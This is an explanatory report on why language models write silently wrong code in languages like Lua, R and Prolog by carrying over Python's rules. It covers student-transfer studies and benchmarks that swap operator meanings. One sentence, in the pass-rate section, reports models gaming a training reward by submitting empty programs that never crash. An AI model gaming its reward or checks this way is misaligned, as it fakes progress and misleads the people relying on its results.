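# Plausible but incorrect code from language models in less-documented programming languages, and why users accept it

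## What a plausible wrong answer in an unfamiliar language looks like

Large language models learn to write code from very large collections of existing text. Their code is fluent and mostly correct in programming languages that are common in those collections, such as Python and JavaScript. They make more mistakes in languages with much less public code, and some of these mistakes are hard to see because the program looks right and runs to the end but gives a wrong result. Some happen because the model applies a rule from a well-known language that doesn't hold in the language it is writing.

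A small constructed example makes this concrete. Suppose a user asks a model for a function that counts the odd numbers in a list, and wants it in Lua, a scripting language that programmers mostly embed in other software such as game engines. In Python the function might look like this:

```python
def count_odd(numbers):
    count = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2:
            count = count + 1
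    return count
```

The percent sign gives the remainder of a division, so `n % 2` is 1 for an odd number and 0 for an even one. The line `if n % 2:` contains no comparison. It works because Python accepts a bare number as a condition and, according to the Python documentation's *Built-in Types*, zero of any numeric type counts as false. Programmers learn the shortcut early: Cafiero, in *Truthiness and falsiness*, a teaching page from the University of Vermont, uses `if x % 2:` to pick out odd numbers. The model now writes the same thing in Lua:

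```lua
function count_odd(numbers)
  local count = 0
  for _, n in ipairs(numbers) do
    if n % 2 then
      count = count + 1
    end
  end
  return count
end
```

In Lua, only `false` and `nil`, which stands for the absence of a value, count as false. Ierusalimschy, de Figueiredo and Celes write in the *Lua 5.5 Reference Manual* that `if` has "the usual meaning and familiar syntax", but add a few lines later that "the number 0 and the empty string also test true". The condition therefore succeeds for every number in the list.

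| `n` | `n % 2` | Python, `if n % 2:` | Lua, `if n % 2 then` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | counts it | counts it |
| 2 | 0 | skips it | counts it |
| 3 | 1 | counts it | counts it |
| 4 | 0 | skips it | counts it |
| Result | | 2 | 4 |

What the Lua function really computes is the length of the list. For 1, 3, 5 it returns 3, which happens to be the right answer, so a user who tries only that list will notice nothing. The repair is an explicit comparison, with `~=` as Lua's sign for "not equal":

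```lua
function count_odd(numbers)
  local count = 0
  for _, n in ipairs(numbers) do
    if n % 2 ~= 0 then
      count = count + 1
    end
  end
  return count
end
```

People get this rule wrong too. The documentation page *Booleans* from Roblox, a game platform where creators write in a dialect of Lua, warns that zero is true there "unlike many other languages". People also make the opposite mistake. When someone on the Lua mailing list pointed out that zero is not false in Lua, Enrico (2016) replied: "I just got reverse-bitten by this in Python".

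### Syntax, semantics and two kinds of error

A programming language's syntax determines which texts are well-formed programs, and its semantics determine what those programs do when they run. The faulty function's Lua syntax is correct, including the `then`, the `do` and the three `end`s. The error is in the semantics, because the same condition has a different effect in Lua than it does in Python.

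Carry-over here means applying the semantics of a known language to another one. It is often harmless. A programmer who assumes that the percent sign gives the remainder is making a true carry-over, because it does so in both languages. Assuming that 0 counts as false is a false carry-over, because that rule holds only in the known language.

Mistakes also differ in whether they produce an error message. If the model had remembered the comparison but written it the Python way, `n % 2 != 0`, the interpreter (the program that runs Lua code) would have stopped at the exclamation mark with a message, because no Lua operator contains that character. That is a visible error, a mistake that stops the program with a message, either before it starts or while it runs. `if n % 2 then` is a silent error, a mistake in a program that runs to the end and gives a wrong result without any message.

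Researchers define error categories differently, which affects what their counts mean. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a test of models on deliberately eccentric programming languages, uses three categories: compile errors, where the text is not a valid program; runtime errors, where the program crashes midway; and logic errors, the only silent kind, where the program runs cleanly but prints the wrong output. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) use "semantic error" for any well-formed program that crashes or fails a test, so their figure for semantic errors includes both visible and silent ones.

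### How a model writes code, and what checks it

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or symbols such as `%`. During training, it predicts each token in existing text from the ones before it. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token a little more probable. The code used for training comes largely from public repositories, where programmers store their projects online. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*, argue that there is no other way to collect enough code.

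When a user sends a request, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so the same request can produce different programs.

After `if n % 2`, Python code often continues with a colon, while Lua code usually continues with a comparison operator and later the word `then`. A model trained on much more Python than Lua could mix the two patterns, putting `then` in the right place but leaving out the comparison. This is only a possible explanation of the error, and it would take experiments to test it. The model's probabilities measure how well a token fits the text so far, and nothing in the generation loop runs the function on 1, 2, 3, 4 and checks the result.

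A compiler must preserve what a program does when it translates code from one language to another, but a language model offers no such guarantee, according to *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an essay from the security company Trail of Bits. The essay describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, leading models at the time, were asked to translate into Python a one-line C function that adds 1 to a whole number. All three wrote the obvious `return n + 1`, and none mentioned that the two languages behave differently when 1 is added to the largest number a C integer can hold. Python produces a bigger number, whereas the C standard leaves the outcome undefined.

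This is a mild case, because few programs reach that number and Trail of Bits concedes that nobody could translate the line exactly without knowing what the C programmer intended. But C and Python are both abundant in training data, so a model can miss a difference between two languages' rules even when it has seen many examples of both.

Some systems check code as the model writes it, using constrained decoding, in which software rejects any candidate token that would break the rules of the language. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) applies this method to a purpose-built, strictly typed variant of Lua. A filter based on ordinary Lua's grammar would not have helped with the odd numbers, because ordinary Lua allows any value as a condition.

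Coding agents are language models that can edit files, run programs and act on the results. An agent that runs the faulty function on 1, 2, 3, 4 gets back 4 and no error message. The agent or the user will notice the mistake only if they know the answer should be 2.

### Pass rate

Researchers work out the correct answers in advance and use them to test the model's code. In the usual format, which Cassano and colleagues describe, each problem has a short description, the first line of a function, and tests that the model never sees. One problem from HumanEval, a widely used collection, asks for the number of vowels in a word, where "y" counts as a vowel only at the end of the word. The model writes the function, which must pass all the hidden tests.

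The pass rate is the share of problems for which the generated program passes every test. Because the output varies, researchers usually run the model several times on each problem. If *c* of *n* attempts succeed, the pass rate for that problem is *c*/*n*, and papers report the average over all problems as "pass@1". If the odd-number function is tested on [1, 2, 3, 4], [1, 3, 5] and an empty list, the faulty version fails only the first test but still counts as a failure.

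This strictness has a practical reason. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) train models by running their programs and rewarding correct output. They also tried giving some reward to programs that ran without errors but printed the wrong output. The models were very likely to exploit this, for instance by submitting empty programs, which never crash.

A pass rate can show that a model does worse in one language than in another, but not how many of the failures a user would have noticed. A program that stops immediately with an error message and one that miscounts without warning both score zero.

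### Which languages are less documented

In this report, a less-documented language is a programming language with little public code and documentation for a model to learn from. Research papers call this a "low-resource language". A familiar language is one that is abundant in training data, such as Python or JavaScript. The label "less-documented" refers only to the quantity of code and documentation, so it applies to Lua even though Lua's manual is complete, careful and free.

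A low-resource language can still have many users. *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation for Low-Resource and Domain-Specific Programming Languages* (Joel, Wu and Fard, 2024) cites an estimate of 1.6 million Lua developers, and it also classes Rust as low-resource, with 3.5 million. The category also includes R and Julia, which statisticians and scientists use, as well as OCaml, Racket, Prolog, and COBOL, which many banks still run. The extreme cases are languages too new to appear much in training data and private languages that companies develop for their own use. Public training text may contain no code in these languages.

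Whether a language counts as low-resource depends on what it is compared with. Giagnorio and colleagues counted public GitHub repositories in July 2025 and found 21.5 million for Python, 517,000 for Lua, 22,200 for Racket and 400 for MoonBit, a recent language. *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models for Code Generation on Low-Resource Language Benchmarks* (2024) treats Lua as low-resource next to Python, Java and JavaScript, while *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* uses Lua partly because models have trained on "substantial amounts" of it.

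Pass rates roughly track the amount of public code in a language. Giagnorio and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on HumanEval and measured scores of 91% in Python, 82% in Lua, 60% in Racket and 8% in Gleam, another young language. But R has almost twice as many repositories as Lua, and the four models in the study still did better in Lua in 11 of 12 comparisons. The researchers suspect that Lua's similarity to Python helps. That similarity also makes `if n % 2 then` look reasonable.

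### How this differs from other coding errors

People easily confuse this mistake with others, such as the well-known one of calling a library function that does not exist. Asked for the odd numbers in a list, a model might write `table.filter(numbers, is_odd)`, modeled on JavaScript's `filter`, but Lua's standard library has no `table.filter`. The missing name evaluates to `nil`, so the program stops with an error message as soon as it tries to make the call. Anyone can confirm the error by searching the manual for the name. Checking that the name exists would not reveal the mistake with `if`, because `if` is a real Lua keyword.

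An ordinary logic error can be as silent as a false carry-over, but it doesn't come from misunderstanding the language. Trail of Bits describes one in Vendetect, a Python tool that finds code copied from one project into another. The tool had crashed on a user's files, and the user turned to Claude, which blamed a function that calls itself and rewrote it as a loop. The crash disappeared, but the tool's output was now empty. The real cause of the crash was two files whose names differed only in capitalisation. The rewritten function was wrong by Python's own rules, and a Python programmer could in principle have found the fault by reading the code closely.

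Reading the odd-number function closely makes matters worse if the same programmer knows Python but not Lua. The plan of going through the list, testing each number and adding one to the count is sound, and every line would do what it should under Python's rules. The programmer will check the code against the same rule that produced the mistake, and will find it correct.

Such an error raises two questions. The first is whether the model's training text contained too little about Lua's rule, or whether it covered the rule and the model followed Python's anyway. The second is why users accept the code, which looks tidy and often comes with a confident explanation. Researchers call it overreliance when a person accepts a system's wrong answer.

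## How rules from one programming language get carried into another

Most carry-over is correct. The two loops below add up the whole numbers from `n` down to 1, in Python and then in Lua:

```python
while n > 0:
    total = total + n
    n = n - 1
```

```lua
while n > 0 do
  total = total + n
  n = n - 1
end
```

If `n` starts at 4 and `total` at 0, both loops finish with a total of 10. The two middle lines are identical. Someone who knows the Python version only has to learn that Lua uses `do` instead of a colon and `end` to close the loop.

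A language model is in a similar position because it uses one set of internal numbers for every language in its training text. Training on Python loops therefore also changes what it predicts in Lua loops. The model should need few Lua examples to learn the rules that the two languages share, but where the rules differ, Python examples make its Lua predictions less accurate and only Lua text can correct them. This would explain why a shortage of Lua text matters most for the rules that differ, but it is inferred from how training works, not measured.

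### Three cases

Researchers in computing education have studied the same pattern in people. Ethel Tshukudu and Quintin Cutts proposed a model of how students move from a first programming language to a second, borrowing from linguists' work on how people learn a second natural language. Tshukudu (2022), in *Understanding conceptual transfer in students learning a new programming language*, sets the model out in full and tests it. In this account a beginner who reads code in a new language looks for familiar syntax, and on finding some, gives it the meaning it had in the old language. That leads to three predictions:

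| Syntax | Meaning | Example from Python and Java | What the student should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Same | A `while` loop | Carry the old meaning over and be right |
| Similar | Different | `7 / 2`, which is 3.5 in Python 3 and 3 in Java | Carry the old meaning over and be wrong |
| Different | Same | A Python dictionary and a Java object, each holding a name and an age | See something new and carry nothing over |

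The model grew out of interviews with five students who were learning Java after Python. In one session Tshukudu asked them to talk through a loop that changes its own counter, along these lines:

```python
for i in range(5):
    if i == 3:
        i = 10
    print(i)
```

```java
for (int i = 0; i < 5; i++) {
    if (i == 3) {
        i = 10;
    }
    System.out.println(i);
}
```

Suppose a loop counts from 0 to 4, but its body changes `i` from 3 to 10 before printing it. Python prints 0, 1, 2, 10, 4, because `range` supplies the next number regardless of changes to `i`. Java prints only 0, 1, 2, 10, because it adds 1 to the changed counter and stops when it finds that 11 is not less than 5. Two students with a year of Python experience explained the Python loop correctly but predicted the same five numbers for Java. One of them said of the Java loop, "I feel it's very similar to Python".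 A student who also knew C++ got both right by comparing the Java loop with the one in C.

The four less experienced students had the opposite problem with Java objects, failing to recognize an idea they already knew from Python dictionaries. After six weeks of Java, they still found objects confusing and never mentioned Python when they talked about them. When Tshukudu put a Java object next to a Python dictionary that did the same job, they began to explain one in terms of the other.

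### How the students scored

Tshukudu followed the interviews with four larger studies at the University of Glasgow. Students read short programs and predicted the output, with equal numbers of questions for each of the three cases. They answered questions in the new language, then matching questions in the old one ten minutes later. The table shows the share of correct answers in two of the studies, calculated from the average scores.

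| | Python, before Java lessons | Java, before Java lessons | Python, after three weeks of Java | Java, after three weeks of Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar syntax, same meaning | 89% | 69% | 90% | 84% |
| Similar syntax, different meaning | 80% | 5% | 85% | 32% |
| Different syntax, same meaning | 72% | 19% | 80% | 47% |
| Students | 46 | 46 | 70 | 70 |

The two halves of the table come from different groups of students, so comparing them doesn't show that anyone improved. A repeat of the first study a year later, with 101 students, gave nearly the same results, with 77% in Python and 8% in Java where the syntax was similar but the meaning was different.

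Students' wrong answers about Java are better evidence of carry-over than low scores alone, since students who have never seen Java may just not know the answer. One question used `==` to compare two arrays (ordered lists of values) with the same contents. In Python the result is true because `==` compares the contents of lists, but in Java it is false because `==` checks whether both names refer to the same array. After three weeks of Java lessons, 94% of the students were right about Python and 11% about Java, and 77% gave the Java answer that matched their Python one. In a real program, this mistake would not produce an error message. Another question gave a variable a whole number and later some text, which Python allows. Most students expected Java to allow it too, but the Java compiler rejects the program, which makes the error visible.

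The model fits less well where syntax and meaning are both shared. It predicts no real drop in scores there, yet before the Java lessons, scores on functions fell from 93% to 57%. Tshukudu attributes the drop to the type declarations in Java functions, which Python's don't have, so the two look less alike than their classification implied. Tshukudu classified them by judgment and checked the classification with lecturers, because there was no standard measure of syntactic similarity.

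The fourth study tested the opposite direction, with 33 postgraduates who had learned Java and were six weeks into Python. They did as predicted on the `for` loop, with 91% right in Java and 15% in Python. On a question about type checking, they did far better in the new language, with 90% right in Python and 33% in Java. Tshukudu suggests that their Java was still fragile after four months and that knowledge can also flow back from the second language to the first. This may well be true, but if carry-over can run in either direction, the model fits almost any gap between the two scores, which makes it harder to prove wrong.

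A replication with a different pair of languages had less consistent results. In *Knowledge Transfer and False Friends*, Du, Schantong and Siegmund gave Java questions to students at Chemnitz University of Technology, most of whom had learned C. One question used a variable outside the loop that had created it. C and Java both forbid this, so knowing C should have helped, but only 16% of the students who knew just C got it right. They should have done badly on a question about joining two pieces of text with `+`, because C has no such operation, but 36% got it right.

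One program in the study assigned 10.5 to an integer variable. C would truncate the value to 10, and Java would not compile the program. Of the 38 wrong answers from students who knew only C, 25 were 10.5, which neither language would produce. Du and colleagues conclude that transfer happens but depends more on the concept than on which of the three cases it belongs to. Their groups were small, so they did not rely on statistical tests. Still, the 10.5 answers suggest that a wrong answer in a new language need not come from the old one.

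### Experienced programmers

Beginners might make these mistakes because they barely know their first language. In *Here We Go Again*, Shrestha, Botta and colleagues (2020) studied programmers with more practice, using 450 questions from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, 30 for each of 15 pairs of languages. Every question related one language to another, and the researchers used the accepted answer to decide whether the writer's assumption was correct. The assumption was incorrect in 276 questions (61%).

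People tend to post when something has gone wrong, so the figure does not mean that programmers are wrong 61% of the time, as the researchers point out. Kotlin is a newer language designed to work alongside Java, and 24 of the 30 questions about that pair contained a false assumption. For Java and C#, which also look much alike, the number was 14, and for Lua and C++ it was 18. Similarity between two languages evidently doesn't determine how often people get the differences wrong.

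Shrestha and colleagues also interviewed 16 professionals, with between 5 and 31 years of experience, who had recently taken up a new language. Most had to teach themselves and looked things up as needed, and several deliberately searched for the counterpart of something they already knew. This helped them start quickly but also led to errors. One had moved from R, which numbers list elements from 1, to Python, which numbers them from 0, and described losing five minutes after typing `a[1]` instead of `a[0]`. Python reports no error for `a[1]` as long as the list has a second element. Another programmer, moving from C# to Ruby, tried to treat everything as new.

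### Four expressions that change meaning

Lua's `if` condition is one of many cases where familiar syntax does something unexpected. The table below shows four more, each with the result a reader would expect from Python's rules. In the first row, `x` holds the numbers 5, 8, 6, 7, 1, 5, 3.

| Language | Expression | Expected from Python | Actual result | Error message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | `x[-1]` | 3 | 8, 6, 7, 1, 5, 3 | None |
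| Smalltalk | `2 + 3 * 4` | 14 | 20 | None |
| APL | `10-3-2` | 5 | 9 | None |
| Prolog | `X = 1 + 2` | `X` is 3 | `X` is the expression `1+2` | None |

**R.** Python adds the length of the sequence to a negative index, according to its reference manual, so with seven numbers `x[-1]` means the last one (position 6, counting from 0). In R, a negative index excludes the element at that position, according to UC Davis DataLab's *Indexing*, a university course text. Safari Books Online's *Trimming Vectors Using Negative Subscripts* demonstrates this with the seven numbers above.

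Whether anyone notices the mistake depends on what the program does next. Printing `x[-1]` shows six numbers where the user expected one. If the program computes `max(x[-1], 4)` to get the larger of the last value and 4, R returns 8, a single plausible number, when the right answer is 4. If the program instead tests `if (x[-1] > 4)`, recent versions of R stop with an error because the condition has six values. If `x` has exactly two elements, dropping the first leaves only the last, so `x[-1]` gives the expected result.

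**Smalltalk.** School arithmetic and Python both multiply before they add. Smalltalk, an early object-oriented language, treats `+` and `*` as messages to the number on their left, gives them equal rank, and evaluates them from left to right. In Smalltalk, `2 + 3 * 4` therefore gives 20 instead of 14. A program that uses this expression to charge a fixed fee of 2 plus 3 for each of 4 items would overcharge without reporting an error. `3 * 4 + 2` gives 14 in both languages, so the error depends on the order of the terms. Writing `2 + (3 * 4)` fixes it.

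**APL.** In APL, a language for calculating with whole tables of numbers, each operation takes everything to its right as its right-hand value. The expression `10-3-2` therefore means 10 − (3 − 2), which is 9. Python works from the left and computes (10 − 3) − 2, which is 5. Someone who writes this expression in APL to subtract two expenses from a budget of 10 adds the second one back. This mistake also produces no error message, and some tests would miss it, such as one where the second expense is 0 and both languages give 7.

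**Prolog.** Prolog is a logic programming language in which `=` asks whether two things can be made to match. With `X = 1 + 2` they can, if `X` stands for the expression `1+2` itself, so Prolog fills that in and does no arithmetic. To calculate, a programmer writes `X is 1 + 2`. Here is a function that should count the items in a list, with the wrong sign in the last line:

```prolog
count([], 0).
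count([_|Rest], N) :-
    count(Rest, M),
    N = M + 1.
```

For a list of three items it returns `0+1+1+1`. Anyone who prints the result will see that it is wrong. However, the test `N > 2` still correctly succeeds, because Prolog evaluates the arithmetic before comparing, while `N == 3` fails because Prolog compares the unevaluated expression with the number. Neither test produces an error message, so one part of a program can work while another takes the wrong branch.

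These examples follow from the languages' rules and show where a model could wrongly carry a rule from one language into another. Knowing how common each error is would require counting cases in real model output.

### Language families

If carry-over helps models, then training on one language should improve their work in another, and more so when the two are alike. Yun, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Language Boundaries*, tested this in two stages. They first needed a measure of likeness. They chose 21 features that programming languages share, such as loops, comparisons and class definitions, and had GPT-4o write 100 snippets for each feature in each of 19 languages, 39,900 in all. Programming experts checked a tenth of them. An embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, then processed every snippet. Averaging the lists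 gave one position for each language, and a clustering procedure sorted the languages into six families:

- C, C++, Java and Swift
- Rust, JavaScript, Dart, Go, Kotlin and PHP
- Python, Visual Basic and AppleScript
- Ruby and Raku
- Fortran and Pascal
- Haskell and Scala

Three embedding models produced very similar groupings. The groups are moderately separated, with a silhouette coefficient of 0.41, where 1 means perfectly distinct groups and 0 means overlapping ones.

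The similarity scores themselves need some care. The formula in the paper is

similarity = ½ + ½ cos(*a*, *b*)

where cos(*a*, *b*) is 1 when the positions of two languages point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Go has the highest average similarity to the others, at 0.39, which by this formula means an average cosine of −0.22. Every other language would have to be lower still. That is impossible, because among 19 directions the average cosine over all pairs can't fall below −1/18, or about −0.06. The published scores must have gone through some further rescaling, so the order of the languages tells us more than the values do.

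In the second stage, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoderBase, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, on 1,500 pairs of code and description in either Java or Python. They then tested how well it could summarize code in English and find the code that fits a description, using 700 samples each from Kotlin, Swift, Haskell and AppleScript.

Every combination improved on the original model. In relative terms, extra training on Java raised the summarization score by 6% to 20% and the search score by 5% to 11%. Extra training on Python raised them by 7% to 16% and 5% to 18%, respectively. Kotlin and Swift gained more from Java on both tasks, while AppleScript gained more from Python.

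This supports the idea that closer languages help more, but there is little evidence that language families themselves matter. Only Java with Swift and Python with AppleScript are pairs from the same family, and Kotlin did better with Java than with Python despite belonging to a different family from Java. Part of the general improvement may also come from the 1,500 descriptions teaching the model what a good description looks like, regardless of programming language. *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* (Chen, Fard and colleagues, 2022), an older study of much smaller models, also found evidence of transfer between languages. Models with no training in Ruby did best on Ruby after extra training on Python. The tasks were also summarization and search, and a model can correctly summarize the purpose of a Lua function as "counts the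 odd numbers" without detecting that the function counts all of them.

In another experiment, Yun and colleagues did run the code. They asked Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 14 billion parameters, to translate 164 Python programs into other languages, either directly or through an intermediate language. Direct translations passed the tests 86% of the time on average, and going through Go raised the rate by about four percentage points. Some of that gain could come from the procedure, which required testing the intermediate program before the model continued.

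JavaScript did worse as an intermediate language even though it scored as similar to many of the target languages. The success rate for translating Python to Java fell from 80% to 75% when the translation went through JavaScript, and most failures on the JavaScript routes were type mismatches. JavaScript freely converts values between types and Java does not, a difference that a similarity score based on how code looks can easily miss. Closely related languages share more rules that a model can safely reuse, but they also have more code that looks the same and behaves differently.

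### How far models resemble students

The comparison with students is soundest where it concerns the languages themselves. `x[-1]` looks the same in R and Python but does different things, so any person or model that relies on familiar syntax risks an error there. The comparison also suggests that if a model is carrying over Python's rules, its wrong programs should compute what Python would have computed, just as most of the Glasgow students gave Python's answer to the Java question about arrays.

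The students' learning process is only an analogy for the model's. Students learn one language and then another, whereas a model usually trains on many languages mixed together, so its "first language" can only mean the one with the most text. The students were also reading programs and predicting their output, while the models are writing programs.

Students and language models seem to differ most where the syntax is different but the meaning is the same. Students got only 19% right in these cases before any lessons. Qwen2.5-Coder translated Python directly into six other languages with success rates between 80% and 89%, which it could hardly have done without connecting different ways of writing the same thing. The tasks are not equivalent, and the model had already seen all those languages, but nothing in its results resembles the students' failure to recognize an object as the equivalent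 of a dictionary.

Students and models also differ in what they have been taught. A student in the first week of Java has not yet learned how `==` treats arrays, but a model may have been trained on the relevant page of the manual many times and still write the code the Python way. Studies of students can't show whether models do this, but experiments can test it directly by swapping the meanings of two operators and telling the model about the swap.

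## Whether models follow a language's stated rules or their habits

Researchers can test whether a model lacks a language's rules or ignores them by putting the complete rules in the prompt, with the meanings of some familiar symbols changed. If the model's answers still fit the symbols' usual meanings, it is following habit despite having the rules.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a test on this idea in *PLSemanticsBench*. They presented a revised version of the paper at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026 under the title *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. The test uses C⋆, a small language modeled on C. It has whole numbers, true and false values, `if` and `while`, but no functions or lists. Each request contains the language's rules and a program, and the model has to predict the final value of every variable without running any code.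 The prompt includes the instruction "You will only use the rules described in the semantics I provide." An answer counts as correct only if every variable is right. The correct values come from a conventional interpreter that follows the same rules.

The researchers wrote the rules in two notations. One comes from the K framework, a system that turns a formal definition of a language into a working interpreter. Its rule for addition looks roughly like this:

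```
I1 + I2  =>  I1 +Int I2
```

In the K notation, the left side of the addition rule is program text, two whole numbers with a plus sign between them. The right side is what replaces it, with `+Int` standing for ordinary addition. Small-step operational semantics uses three rules for the same work, one to simplify the left operand, one to simplify the right operand and one to add the results. The whole language takes 36 rules in K and 78 in the small-step notation.

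### One program under three sets of rules

Thimmaiah and colleagues used the standard rules and two altered sets. In the swapped set, twelve operators exchange meanings in pairs, such as plus with minus, multiplication with division, less-than with greater-than, "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". In the unknown-symbol set, characters from the long-extinct Caucasian Albanian script replace every operator and most keywords, and the rules define what each character does.

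Here is a small constructed program in C⋆:

```c
int n;
n = (8 + 2);
if (n < 5) { n = (n + 1); } else { n = (n * 3); };
```

In the unknown-symbol version it might look like this, with geometric shapes standing in for the old script:

```
int n;
n ◇ (8 ★ 2);
▷ (n ● 5) { n ◇ (n ★ 1); } ◁ { n ◇ (n ■ 3); };
```

| | Standard rules | Swapped rules | Unknown symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | `n` is 0 | `n` is 0 | `n` is 0 |
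| Line 2 | 8 plus 2 is 10 | 8 minus 2 is 6 | 8 plus 2 is 10 |
| Condition in line 3 | Is 10 less than 5? No | Is 6 greater than 5? Yes | Is 10 less than 5? No |
| Final value of `n` | 10 times 3 is 30 | 6 minus 1 is 5 | 10 times 3 is 30 |

A model that ignores the swapped rules will answer 30. Applying only one of them also gives a wrong answer, 18 if the model applies only the rule that plus subtracts and 11 if it applies only the rule that less-than means greater-than. The unknown symbols have no ordinary meaning, so the model has to look up each one or guess what it does.

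### Results on short programs

The easiest of the three collections holds 162 programs that the researchers adapted by hand from C++ solutions to coding exercises. Half have 19 lines or fewer, and meaningless variable names keep models from guessing what a program is for. The table shows the percentage of programs that four models got completely right when given the rules in K notation. All four are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. DS-Llama 70B is a version of Meta's Llama that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason. OpenAI made o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, and Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro.

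| Model | No rules given | Standard rules | Swapped rules | Unknown symbols | Loss from swap | Loss from unknown symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Llama 70B | 80 | 88 | 2 | 58 | 86 | 30 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 41 | 84 | 59 | 16 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 | 94 | 20 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 3 | 6 |

The last two columns show the loss from the swap and the loss from unknown symbols, in percentage points. Each loss is accuracy under the standard rules minus accuracy under the swapped rules or with the unknown symbols, respectively.

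C⋆ looks so much like C that o3-mini got 94% of the programs right without seeing any rules (the "no rules" column). Its 100% under the standard rules is therefore weak evidence that it was following them, which is why the altered versions are necessary.

o3-mini scored 84% with unknown symbols from an extinct alphabet, but only 41% when familiar symbols had new meanings. If the models' only problem were ignorance of the language, the unknown symbols should have been at least as hard, because a model can learn what they do only from the stated rules. o3-mini could evidently find out what a symbol meant and apply it. The obvious difference is that it had already learned a meaning for familiar symbols such as the plus sign, and the old meaning interferes with the new one, as we would expect from false carry-over.

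Thimmaiah and colleagues also read samples of the failures under the swap and found that the models failed mainly because they did not use the new meanings. A count would be stronger evidence. Tshukudu, for example, counted the students who gave exactly the answer that Python's rules would produce.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception. It lost slightly more from the unknown symbols than from the swap, but the difference is about five programs out of 162.

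### Step-by-step reasoning

Writing out its work might help a model do better, since it can then look up each operator as it comes. The researchers tested this with four models that normally answer directly, asking first for the answer alone and then for step-by-step reasoning followed by the answer. The table shows the change in accuracy on the same short programs with K rules.

| Model | Standard rules | Swapped rules | Unknown symbols |
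|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27 → 70 | 6 → 2 | 14 → 48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 29 → 77 | 4 → 8 | 12 → 56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29 → 75 | 4 → 3 | 12 → 56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26 → 78 | 6 → 2 | 8 → 38 |

Reasoning made a large difference under the standard rules and with the unknown symbols, but almost none under the swap, where three of the four models did slightly worse with it. This also fits the idea that the models follow habit. If a model reads plus as addition, working carefully through the program only makes it more likely to reach the answer that ordinary addition gives.

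Reasoning may still help models override their habits. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro also reason before they answer, and they did far better under the swap. But DS-Llama 70B reasons too, and it scored 2%.

### Other explanations

The argument from the two losses depends on the comparison between the two altered versions, and that comparison could mislead in several ways.

Models might fail because they can't read formal rules at all. To check this, Thimmaiah and colleagues gave them multiple-choice questions in which the model either matched an English description to one of five formal rules or did the reverse. The wrong options came from closely related rules where possible. For example, a question about adding two numbers might also offer the rule that only simplifies the left side of an addition. This check matters less for the swap than it may seem, because a model that couldn't read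 the notation should also have failed on the unknown symbols.

Models may be able to guess some of the unknown symbols from context without using the stated rules. For example, a symbol between a loop counter and the number 1 is probably a plus sign. Guessing alone can hardly explain GPT-5-mini's 94% score, since "less than" and "less than or equal to" fit in the same places and often lead to different results, but it could account for part of the weaker models' scores. The researchers ran their no-rules condition only on ordinary programs. Running it on the unknown-symbol programs would show how much a model can guess.

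Replacing the operators with rare characters lengthens the median short program from 81 tokens to 142, because rare characters often take several tokens each. If the extra length has any effect, it should make the unknown symbols harder and so hide part of the difference. The researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o-mini with symbols that take one token each, and accuracy fell by one to three points. That suggests length matters little, but they tested only one weak model. The repeat's baseline is also puzzling, because accuracy for step-by-step reasoning under K rules is 18%, compared with 38% in the main results.

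A program is marked wrong if any of its variables is wrong, so small differences in skill could produce large differences in the score. Counting individual variables gives smaller losses, but the swap still lowers accuracy more than the unknown symbols do. On average, o3-mini got 59% of a program's variables right under the swap and 92% with the unknown symbols, while DS-Llama 70B got 33% and 73%.

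Thimmaiah and colleagues ran the reasoning models three times. The standard deviation between runs was usually below two percentage points and never above 5.2, so chance can't account for a gap as large as o3-mini's.

The size of the loss depends heavily on how the rules are written. QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 98% under the standard rules in both notations. Under the swap, it scored 71% with the K rules and 7% with the small-step rules. o3-mini did better with the small-step rules, scoring 63% compared with 41% with the K rules. Both models still did worse with the swap than with the unknown symbols in either notation, so the direction of the effect is much better established than any particular percentage.

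A second task in the same benchmark gives more mixed results. The model is given one statement and the current values of the variables, and has to list in order the rules that an interpreter would apply. With K rules, o3-mini again did worse under the swap (65%) than with the unknown symbols (84%). But GPT-5-mini did about equally well on both (83% and 82%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro and QwQ 32B did better under the swap. This may be because the task is largely matching. To list the rule for `8 + 2`, a model only has to find the rule with a plus sign, which is the right one whether plus adds or subtracts. If so, the habit causes errors when the model works out a result, after it has found the correct rule. The experiment wasn't designed to separate those two steps, so this is a guess.

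### Longer programs

On the short programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have hardly any trouble with the swap. The other two collections are harder. In one, a language model translated competition programs from C++, and the median length is 106 lines. In the other, a program called a fuzzer generated random but valid code with deeply nested loops and conditions, and the median length is 794 lines. These are Gemini's scores with K rules:

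| Programs | Standard rules | Swapped rules | Unknown symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| Translated by a model | 94 | 85 | 91 |
| Generated by a fuzzer | 69 | 26 | 49 |

The longer programs are harder under any rules, but the loss from the swap grows from 3 points to 43, while the loss from the unknown symbols grows from 6 to 20.

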